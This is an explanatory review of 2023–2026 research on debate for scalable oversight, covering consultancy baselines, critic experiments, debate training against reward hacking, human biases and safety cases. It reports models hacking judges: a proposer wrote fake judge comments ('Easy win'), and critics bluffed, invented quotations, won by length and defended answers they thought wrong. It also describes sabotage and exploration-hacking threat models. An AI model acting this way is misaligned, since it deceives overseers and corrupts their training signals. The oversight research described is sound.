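### The baseline

The usual baseline for debate is consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for an answer and the judge can often ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to a 2023 paper by Michael and colleagues, and notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge.

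In the original version of consultancy, the experimenters tell the consultant which of two answers to defend, and half the time they assign the wrong one. If the judge accepts a share *a* of the right answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, its accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2. A judge that always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, however much the consultant knows. Open consultancy removes this limit by letting the consultant choose its answer.

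*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the original version with stories that the judge couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% without help. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tried nine tasks with model judges, and debate beat this kind of consultancy on all of them. But debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters could quote a text that the judge hadn't seen. When the judge could see everything, the results were mixed and any gains were small.

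### Five pairs of models

A judge of code usually does see everything, so the second result is the worrying one for critics. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps such a judge. A proposer writes a solution. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, says whether it agrees. Both then give two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. The judge also ruled on shorter versions:

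| Format | What the judge sees besides the task |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The solution |
| Consultancy | The solution and the proposer's speeches in its defense |
| One critique | The solution and the critic's opening statement |
| Full debate | The solution, the critic's opening statement and both sides' speeches |

The instructions describe this debate as a collaborative review that both sides can win, so it isn't zero-sum. The critic loses if it objects to a solution that the judge finds correct. To the extent that a prompt can create incentives, the critic's are closer to those of the helper in recursive reward modelling than to Bob's.

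The code tasks were 976 competition problems from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is right. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and produce a new grid with every cell correct.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge that approves nearly everything. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones:

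F1 for a class = 2 × correct verdicts of that class / (all verdicts of that class + all solutions that belong to it)

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge that approves all of them is 75% accurate. Its F1 is 150/175 = 0.86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. Another judge rejects 15 of the wrong solutions and mistakenly rejects 5 right ones. Its accuracy is 85%, 10 points higher, but its macro-F1 is 0.78.

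| Debater and judge | Tasks | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Gain from one critique over answer only | Verdicts that stayed the same without the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +18.5 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +17.7 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +14.0 | 94.1% |
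| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +2.3 | 86.6% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, and the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. Adding the speeches made no significant difference to macro-F1 but raised the cost, from about $0.13 to $0.49 per puzzle for the Gemini pair. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, the speeches changed 104 rejections to approvals and 28 approvals to rejections, but the verdicts were no more accurate overall.

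Most of the benefit came from approving fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, such approvals fell from 16–28% of all verdicts under consultancy to 8–19% under debate. Approving a wrong solution is more harmful in training than rejecting a right one, because the wrong solution earns a reward. On logic puzzles, the proposer's own speeches had made this error more common. With them, Opus 4.5 approved more wrong grids (27.7% of verdicts, up from 16.0%), though it rejected far fewer right ones (2.5%, down from 21.0%).

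Extra text alone doesn't explain the gain either. On code, adding a second consultant with its own solution made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

The choice of tasks also matters, because a critic can correctly identify a flaw in a solution that is graded as correct. In pilot debates on mathematics, models reached correct final answers through invalid steps, so a valid objection to a step was only weak evidence that the answer was wrong. An automated review of BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks, found quality problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. In one task, the description specifies a series covering January 1 to 10 "inclusive", which is ten days, but the test requires nine.

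### A better critic and a judge that checks

To explain why debate failed in two pairs, Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than repeat them. All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that advantage alone can't explain why only two pairs failed.

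Their error counts make the first condition easy to see. These are accuracies, rounded:

| Judge | Judge with answer only | Critic's own verdicts | Judge after full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 92% |
| Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 78% |

The judge ended up about as accurate as the critic when the critic was much better than the judge, but otherwise the critic could do little to improve the judge's accuracy.

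The table also suggests that dropping the judge and using the critic's verdict as the label would have been much cheaper and about as accurate in all three successful pairs. Recchia and colleagues had asked that oversight methods do better than simply trusting the model, and these debates barely meet that standard. A judge is meant to guard against a critic that may not deserve trust, but the experiments gave these critics no reason to mislead.

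For the second condition, Claude Opus read transcripts of correct verdicts and noted whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the successful pairs, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The other two judges checked less when they saw one critique than when they saw only the answer. The rate fell from 67% to 16% for gpt-oss-20B and from 61% to 25% for Qwen3-4B. No person verified these labels, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

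The experiment can't show that both conditions are necessary, because the same two pairs met neither condition. Failing the first would be enough to explain the null results, since even a judge that checks every claim gains little from a critic that knows no more than it does.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives another reason to think that weak judges make poor use of an argument. In its format, two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of competing. With one pair of models, this format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but debate did better by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger judges.

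### How much of the gain was the prompt

The original prompt for judging code told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to look for a failing input itself. This sometimes led the judge to make one up. In one debate, both sides correctly called a program sound, but the judge rejected it. The judge claimed that the program would overwrite the last item of a list when an index was −1, a case that the line above rules out.

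Elasky and colleagues therefore had the judge rule again on the same Qwen3.5-122B transcripts with a simpler prompt, and also tried a judge as large as the debaters:

| Judge and prompt | Macro-F1 after consultancy | Macro-F1 after debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

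The gain shrinks because the baseline improves while the score after debate hardly changes. About half of the original 14 points therefore came from a prompt that hurt the judge when it had no critic. Elasky and colleagues accept 7.3 points as the better estimate. They didn't test a simpler prompt on the logic puzzles, where the gains might also shrink. However, a simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because that judge began to produce verdicts that the software couldn't read.

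### What happened in two of the debates

The problem "Construct a tree" gives two numbers, *n* and *s*. The program has to build a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if none exists. A point's subtree is the point and everything below it. With three points, a root with two leaves gives the smallest possible sum, 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and a chain gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. In general, *s* must be at least 2*n* − 1, so the answer for *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 is "No".

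The proposer's program refuses only when *s* is less than *n* or above the maximum. Given *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it prints "Yes" and a tree whose sum is 5. A judge that saw only the program approved it after tracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. After the debate, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, got a sum of 5 and rejected the program.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* credits the critic with pointing out the minimum and supplying the failing case, but in the published transcript the critic agreed with the program throughout. Its first speech included some of its private reasoning, in which it worked out the 2*n* − 1 bound, realized that the program might be wrong and decided to defend it anyway because its instructions told it not to change position. The proposer's reply then dismissed the input *n* = 2, *s* = 2 as an extreme case. The judge had a hint, but it chose the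 decisive test itself and ruled that the critic was wrong too.

In the successful logic example, the judge also followed a lead that the critic had abandoned. The proposer's grid had 165 wrong cells out of 400. The critic noticed that the grid contained two copies of the input, but dropped the objection and agreed with the proposer. The judge went back to the objection, found only one copy in each of the worked examples, and rejected the grid. Both examples are odd illustrations of a method that is supposed to work by passing on the critic's better verdicts.

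The example of failure also needs correcting. The task in "Blocked Points" is to find how many grid points must be blocked so that no path of unit steps leads from inside a circle of radius *n* to the outside. The proposer's program prints 1 for *n* = 0, and otherwise four times the smallest power of two that is at least *n*. This matches the sample answers of 4, 8 and 16 for *n* = 1, 2 and 3, but for *n* = 4 the program prints 16 and the correct answer is 20.

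The judge was right to dismiss the critic's objection that the program fails at *n* = 0, because the submitted program contains a special case for zero. The critic was attacking a different program, one that prints 4*n*. Elasky and colleagues instead say that the objection was correct and that the judge invented the special case. The judge's mistake was to take the expected answers from the proposer's formula. Its table of checks lists 64 as both the output and the expected answer for *n* = 10, but the correct number is 56, since the formula for *n* ≥ 1 is 4 × ⌊√2 × *n*⌋.

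So the critic reached the right verdict for a false reason, and checking its claim would not have exposed the bug. Its opening statement had been just the word "DISAGREE". If gpt-oss critics often opened that way, a judge shown only the opening had nothing to check, which could explain some of the judge's low checking rate.

### The answer that survives its strongest critique

Elasky and colleagues took the proposer's solution as given. In training, a proposer would shift toward whatever solutions win. Gould and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment imitated this effect without training any models. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In the longer version it also wrote 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and roughly $500 per question. A weaker judge read each combination and gave a probability J that the solution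 was right.

With unlimited selection, the proposer picks the solution *a* that does best against its most damaging critique *c*:

max over *a* of ( min over *c* of J(*a*, *c*) )

A rebuttal *r* adds a third layer, giving max over *a* of ( min over *c* of ( max over *r* of J(*a*, *c*, *r*) ) ). These are the 2018 formulas with degrees of confidence replacing yes and no, maximums replacing "there is", and minimums replacing "for every". Best-of-N selection controls how strongly each side optimizes its move, and at N = 1 the move is random.

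A made-up example with two solutions and two critiques of each shows how the game works:

| Solution | J without a critique | J after first critique | J after second critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| B (right) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Without a critic, the proposer submits A. Against a critic that picks its critique at random, B does better, 0.55 to 0.45. A critic that always finds the most damaging critique only widens B's lead.

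The real experiment went much the same way. Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions drawn from LiveCodeBench programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B. The team measured how often the selected solution was right, regardless of how accurate the judge's verdicts were in general.

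- **No critic:** Selecting the solutions that the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. On the programming problems it lowered accuracy while the proposer won more often, which is judge hacking.
- **A critic:** Adding one generally raised accuracy, and it counteracted the judge hacking on programming and Lean. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference.
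- **A rebuttal:** Adding one raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles. On Lean proofs it lowered accuracy, and the proposer won more often.

Giving the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate contained didn't match the gains on programming or puzzles, but it worked better than debate on Lean.

In the two-step test of 2022, selecting the most damaging critique never worked as well as a plain discriminator. In the 2026 experiment, a critic did improve on the judge's unaided score, though apparently not because it looked for the worst flaw. The team reported in a follow-up comment that averaging the judge's scores over several additional critiques and rebuttals helped a lot, but selecting the most effective ones added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

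One programming problem shows that a stronger critique can lead the judge to reject a wrong solution, and that the judge may do little to check the critique. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star with *N* arms of length *M*, starting at the center. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) from a single sample. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. A weak critique checked this case but contained a miscalculation that confirmed 6, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4 as the right answer, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero. The right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first tip and, on average, four more to reach the other. The case does refute the formula, but the stronger critique's arithmetic was also wrong.

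### Why the two studies differ on rebuttals

Rebuttals changed little in the first study and sometimes mattered in the second. The critics' instructions may explain the difference, since rebuttals would mainly help when the critic always objects. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree, and it objected to a right solution in only about 1% to 11% of all cases. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic from conceding anything, so every right solution faced a false objection that the proposer had to rebut.

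The Lean result fits the worry that a reply can also persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer. The proposer had to defend its proof whether or not it worked, and a weak judge may be unable to tell whether a particular Lean command finishes a proof. Neither study varied only the critic's freedom to agree, so this explanation remains a guess.

### What 28 questions can show

Twenty-eight questions are enough to show that selecting against a weak judge can make answers worse, and that a critic can prevent this. The large effects also held up reasonably well with other debaters and judges, and on 30 randomly chosen questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The original questions were harder on average because the team had picked ones that Sonnet solved at most 60% of the time.

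There are too few questions to show that a stronger critic is useless. The thousands of critiques make the result for each question more precise, but they don't add questions. Suppose the benefit of a stronger critic varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average benefit over the ten programming problems would then have a margin of error of about 12 points, so a gain of 5 would be too small to detect. The benefit did vary between these problems. On five of them, the stronger critic helped by finding an input that broke the program. On another, even the best of ten critiques found no such input, and selecting for persuasiveness made the result worse. Arcadia Alignment itself calls the question of critic optimization unresolved.

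The team also switched off the debaters' reasoning to save money. A critic would often announce a flaw, realize it wasn't one and move on to another, which gave the judge good reason to doubt the real flaw when the critic reached it. The main judge answered with a single word. When the team let it reason first on the programming problems, accuracy without a critic improved, but the other results barely changed.

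Best-of-N also carries nothing over from one question to the next, whereas a trained proposer could learn a trick that fools the judge on every question, and a trained critic could learn to expose it.

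## 2026: Training the critic as an opponent

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but Elasky and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment studied debaters that had never been trained to debate. An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train debaters and made judges more accurate, whereas a 2023 attempt had found no significant increase in accuracy. But in both studies the experimenters assigned the answers that debaters had to defend, and half of those answers were wrong. In 2026 two teams let the proposer choose its own answer and rewarded a critic for getting that answer rejected.

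### One model in both roles

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used competition mathematics problems to train a single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of human raters.) The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same during training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

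1. Alice reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes that go to her. Bob's reward is 1 − *r*.

If Alice gets six of the eight votes, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. If Bob's critique swung two more votes to him, each would earn 0.5, so Bob gains what Alice loses. He earns the most if the judge rejects every solution, right or wrong.

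The team used the right answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run, where it trained Alice on whether her answers were right. In another comparison run, it trained Alice alone with the same judge.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Kenton and colleagues tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

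TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right ones that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. In this made-up example, 70 of 100 solutions are right both before and after Alice learns to charm the judge:

| | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Alice's average reward | MCC |
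|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| After | 69 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Alice's reward rises although her mathematics hasn't improved. The MCC would also fall if a critic talked the judge into rejecting nearly everything.

Without a critic, the real training run was worse than this example. Reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy peaked early, then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

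| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Alice alone, rewarded by the judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob, rewarded by the judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for true answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered this share of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The percentage is less certain than it looks. It would be 23% if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval. That interval is too narrow because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 77.3% comes from a single run.

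A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that maintains its peak accuracy is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

### What Alice and Bob learned to write

When trained with only the judge, Alice learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or an imaginary Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

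One problem concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and the secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities, because letter 9 may already be typed or may be typed at any of *k* + 1 points among them. Adding these up over every possible set of remaining letters gives 704. Alice counted only the sets, which gives 2⁷ = 128, and assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 next. The judge approved the solution, in which Alice wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and claimed an "Easy win".

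With a real Bob, Alice no longer wrote such comments, though she still took shortcuts. Some of Bob's critiques were good. In one problem, Alice had to minimize the product of two quantities that add up to 8. She found a lower bound for one of them and assumed the quantity could reach that bound, which gave a minimum of about 15.86. Bob pointed out that at that value, a cubic equation that must have three positive roots has only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the solution. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97.

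Bob also learned to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. He learned the same behavior whether or not he was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for checks that could prove them wrong instead of for general disagreement, but Bob earned the same reward for winning a vote by bluffing as for winning one by finding an error.

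### Winning by length

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long texts. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed.

If the critic always wins, the proposer earns the same reward for right and wrong solutions and has nothing to learn from. Suppose the judge approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. A right solution then earns the proposer 0.6 more on average than a wrong one. If long critiques push the approval rates down to 4% and 2%, the difference is only 0.02, and noise in the votes can easily hide it.

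Bob also benefits from moving second, because he can fit his critique to Alice's solution, while she has to write a solution that will survive any critique he might make.

The main experiments therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. At 150 words, Bob used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy did not drop. Kenton and colleagues think that without a limit like this, debate training would by default produce critics that hack the judge.

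The 150-word limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error, in which case it may do better by bluffing.

### An opponent is not a reviewer

Google DeepMind's team would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. The team compares Bob to a defense attorney who argues the case regardless of the facts, and accepts that Bob may lie. Bob is therefore a different product from CriticGPT. As a rater's assistant, the trained Bob would almost never approve anything.

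Making Bob both honest and convincing proved difficult. In a separate experiment, the team held Alice fixed and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. The result resembles the critique-discriminator gap of 2022, with a model in place of the human judge.

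Training Bob still seems to have been worthwhile for its effect on Alice. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment had found that a critique chosen at random helped about as much as the most damaging of ten. The difference could arise because a frozen critic can't respond to tricks that Alice learns during training, while best-of-N selection gives her no chance to learn any. The frozen-critic runs were too preliminary to settle this.

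The team also tried two remedies without a critic. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making Alice number her steps lowered her peak accuracy. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, everything happened faster. Learning to persuade also carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did, because a weakness of the judge is the same on every problem while the mathematics needed is different.

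### When a rebuttal helped

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could then hardly solve a problem itself and had to rely on the debaters. Bob responded with what the researchers call "audacious bluffs", inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem.

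Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had achieved with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs, an extra round did not help with the normal judge, which could already check quotations against the solution. The weakened judge could detect a false quotation only if someone pointed it out.

Alice's rebuttals weren't calm either. She learned to use capital letters and to accuse Bob. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with a rebuttal than without one, which fits the original reason for including it.

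The team also told the debaters to deceive. When told to give wrong answers, Alice complied at first, sometimes clumsily ("Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer"), but training overrode the instruction and her accuracy reached about the usual peak. When told to mislead the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors, which the judge kept accepting, but Alice's accuracy still improved. However, a prompt is easy to override, and the team left the study of misbehavior learned in training to later work.

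### Why another team's critics misled the judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less reassuring result. Kenton and colleagues summarize it as the proposer becoming more accurate while the critic's reward hacking got worse. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated solutions to MATH problems before a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. Proposers trained through debate did better than those trained with the same judge but no critic, and worse than those trained on the true answers. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic learned to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. In a version where the critic spoke again after the rebuttal, it first called the solution correct, then attacked it once the proposer could no longer reply.

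Accuracy can improve even when the judge rejects most correct solutions, because the training compared each solution's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still receive a higher reward on average.

The two teams explain the critic's behavior differently. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules of the game, which rewarded their critic only for rejections and gave it the last word. But Bob had the same incentives and also spoke last, so those rules alone can't explain why his judge stayed reliable.

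Kenton and colleagues attribute the judge hacking to easy problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of them, so its critic rarely had a real error to find. If 95% of solutions are right, an honest critic has an error to point out in only 5% of debates, and inventing flaws is the main way to win. This is plausible, but hard problems alone are not enough to keep a critic honest, because Google DeepMind's own runs without a word limit also ended in judge hacking, on problems that left plenty to criticize.

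Length and the judge's ability are at least as likely to matter. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens per turn, several times Bob's limit. Their critic also misled a stronger judge more slowly and less severely, and Bob similarly bluffed more when facing the weakened judge. Neither team varied one factor at a time across both setups, and the results Wells and colleagues plotted came from a single random seed.

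### Do people fall for it too?

Verbose critiques and capital letters worked on language models, but people might see through them. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested four such strategies on human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

The study used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both presented facts, argued their case and gave a rebuttal. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, making 68 debates. In the manipulated debates, either the true or the false side used a manipulative strategy, which changed only that side's arguments and rebuttals. Each participant judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. After exclusions, 369 participants remained in the analysis.

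| Strategy | Shift toward the side that used it, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting favorable information early, as an anchor | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Logical fallacies, such as false dilemmas | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Technical and legal jargon | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity, with an extra supporting reason | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | +8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

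No single strategy had a statistically significant effect, but the combined shift is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002). A side that would win half the time without manipulation would win about 58.6% of the time with it.

Even this modest advantage could lead a model to use the manipulative style much more often after training. RLHF with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that style by about 32, by the same calculation as for the invented citations. Liu and colleagues manipulated only one side at a time, whereas in a real debate both sides would learn the tricks, and their effects might partly cancel out.

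The researchers probably enlarged the effect by keeping a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six language models toward the manipulated side and none the other way. They also told the debaters which strategies to use, so the study doesn't show that models would discover these strategies in training, though Bob's long critiques suggest that they could discover at least one.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the difference may be because the second pair of stories was harder.

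Only 30% of participants could identify the manipulated side, and they chose it less often than the others (48% against 63%). People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Directing judges toward evidence might help, but the people who noticed it unprompted may have been more careful readers to begin with.

Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so the study doesn't show that people judge better without one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) makes a case for human judges in its title. If weaker models don't correct their judgments, that is a problem for training like Google DeepMind's, which relies on a weaker model. The paper also tests panels of judges and cites a theoretical result that diverse juries may reduce the risk of dishonest debaters exploiting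 a systematic error, though a jury helps only if its members don't share that error.

### What later theory asks of a critic

The 2018 theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) showed that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The number of human judgments also stays constant as the task grows. To train a model that drafts contracts, for instance, a rater would read only a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract. The method requires the proposer to write out an argument that a person could, in principle, check from beginning to end.

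A single critique can be enough when every step of a computation is on record. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) counted how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob, the critic, names one that doesn't follow. For a computation with about a million steps (2²⁰), the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which step Bob means, and 3 for Alice's result and its two inputs.

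This fails if Bob knows that a mistake exists but can't find it, as happened in OpenAI's debates between people. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the critic's job for such cases:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
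4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

In the last round, Alice earns the size of Bob's error if she names its direction correctly and loses that amount if she doesn't. She can also accept his estimate and earn nothing. If Bob gives a false claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice says this is too high, she earns 0.9. Earlier rounds work similarly, but the rewards are smaller and are based on comparing Bob's estimates with each other.

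Suppose Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of them false, and neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob has to find the false one and has a one in ten chance of guessing right. Under the new rules, he gives each claim a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that they can't all be true. If Alice picks one at random and calls his estimate too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, so she no longer benefits from hiding a mistake from both sides.

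An honest Alice can still win if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

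Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Overturning a quarter of the positive studies removes the majority, so ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold, has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can mean that one step is certainly wrong. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence better than long chains of deduction. It rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is safe but not useful.

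Stability also affects the size of the reward. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1/256. A payoff this small would be hard to learn from if the judge's verdicts were noisy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves, in its own framework, that learning through debate can be brittle when the judge is unreliable. It also proves that rewarding the debaters as opponents can work less well than having them cooperate.

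### The safety case and the evidence for it

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one at the UK AI Security Institute. It concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an isolated data center and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

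1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training while the agent is in use keeps the error rate low.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The best evidence for the first claim is a test in which Kenton and colleagues matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving, and the team saw no sign of the two cycling through the same strategies, which Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. But a stable contest could leave better strategies undiscovered. A model might avoid a strategy on purpose so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues would need evidence against this and don't yet know how to get it.

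Results on competition mathematics partly support the second claim, since debate made answers more accurate than training with the judge alone. At peak accuracy, about a quarter of the answers were still wrong, although training on true answers left nearly as many wrong. The claim also requires that judges make no large systematic errors, though random errors should average out over training. The word limit, the bluffs and the detective stories are evidence that neither model judges nor people can be trusted to avoid systematic errors without further help.

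None of the experiments described so far met the conditions of the newer protocols, because Bob never had to estimate probabilities and Alice's solutions didn't have to be stable. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. They used long reading tasks with checkable answers and matched the rewards to the theory, and they call the result "Incentive Misalignment" in the paper's subtitle.

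The third and fourth claims remain untested because none of these teams deployed a debate-trained agent and kept training it. Buhl and colleagues themselves do not think a strong safety argument of this kind is possible yet.
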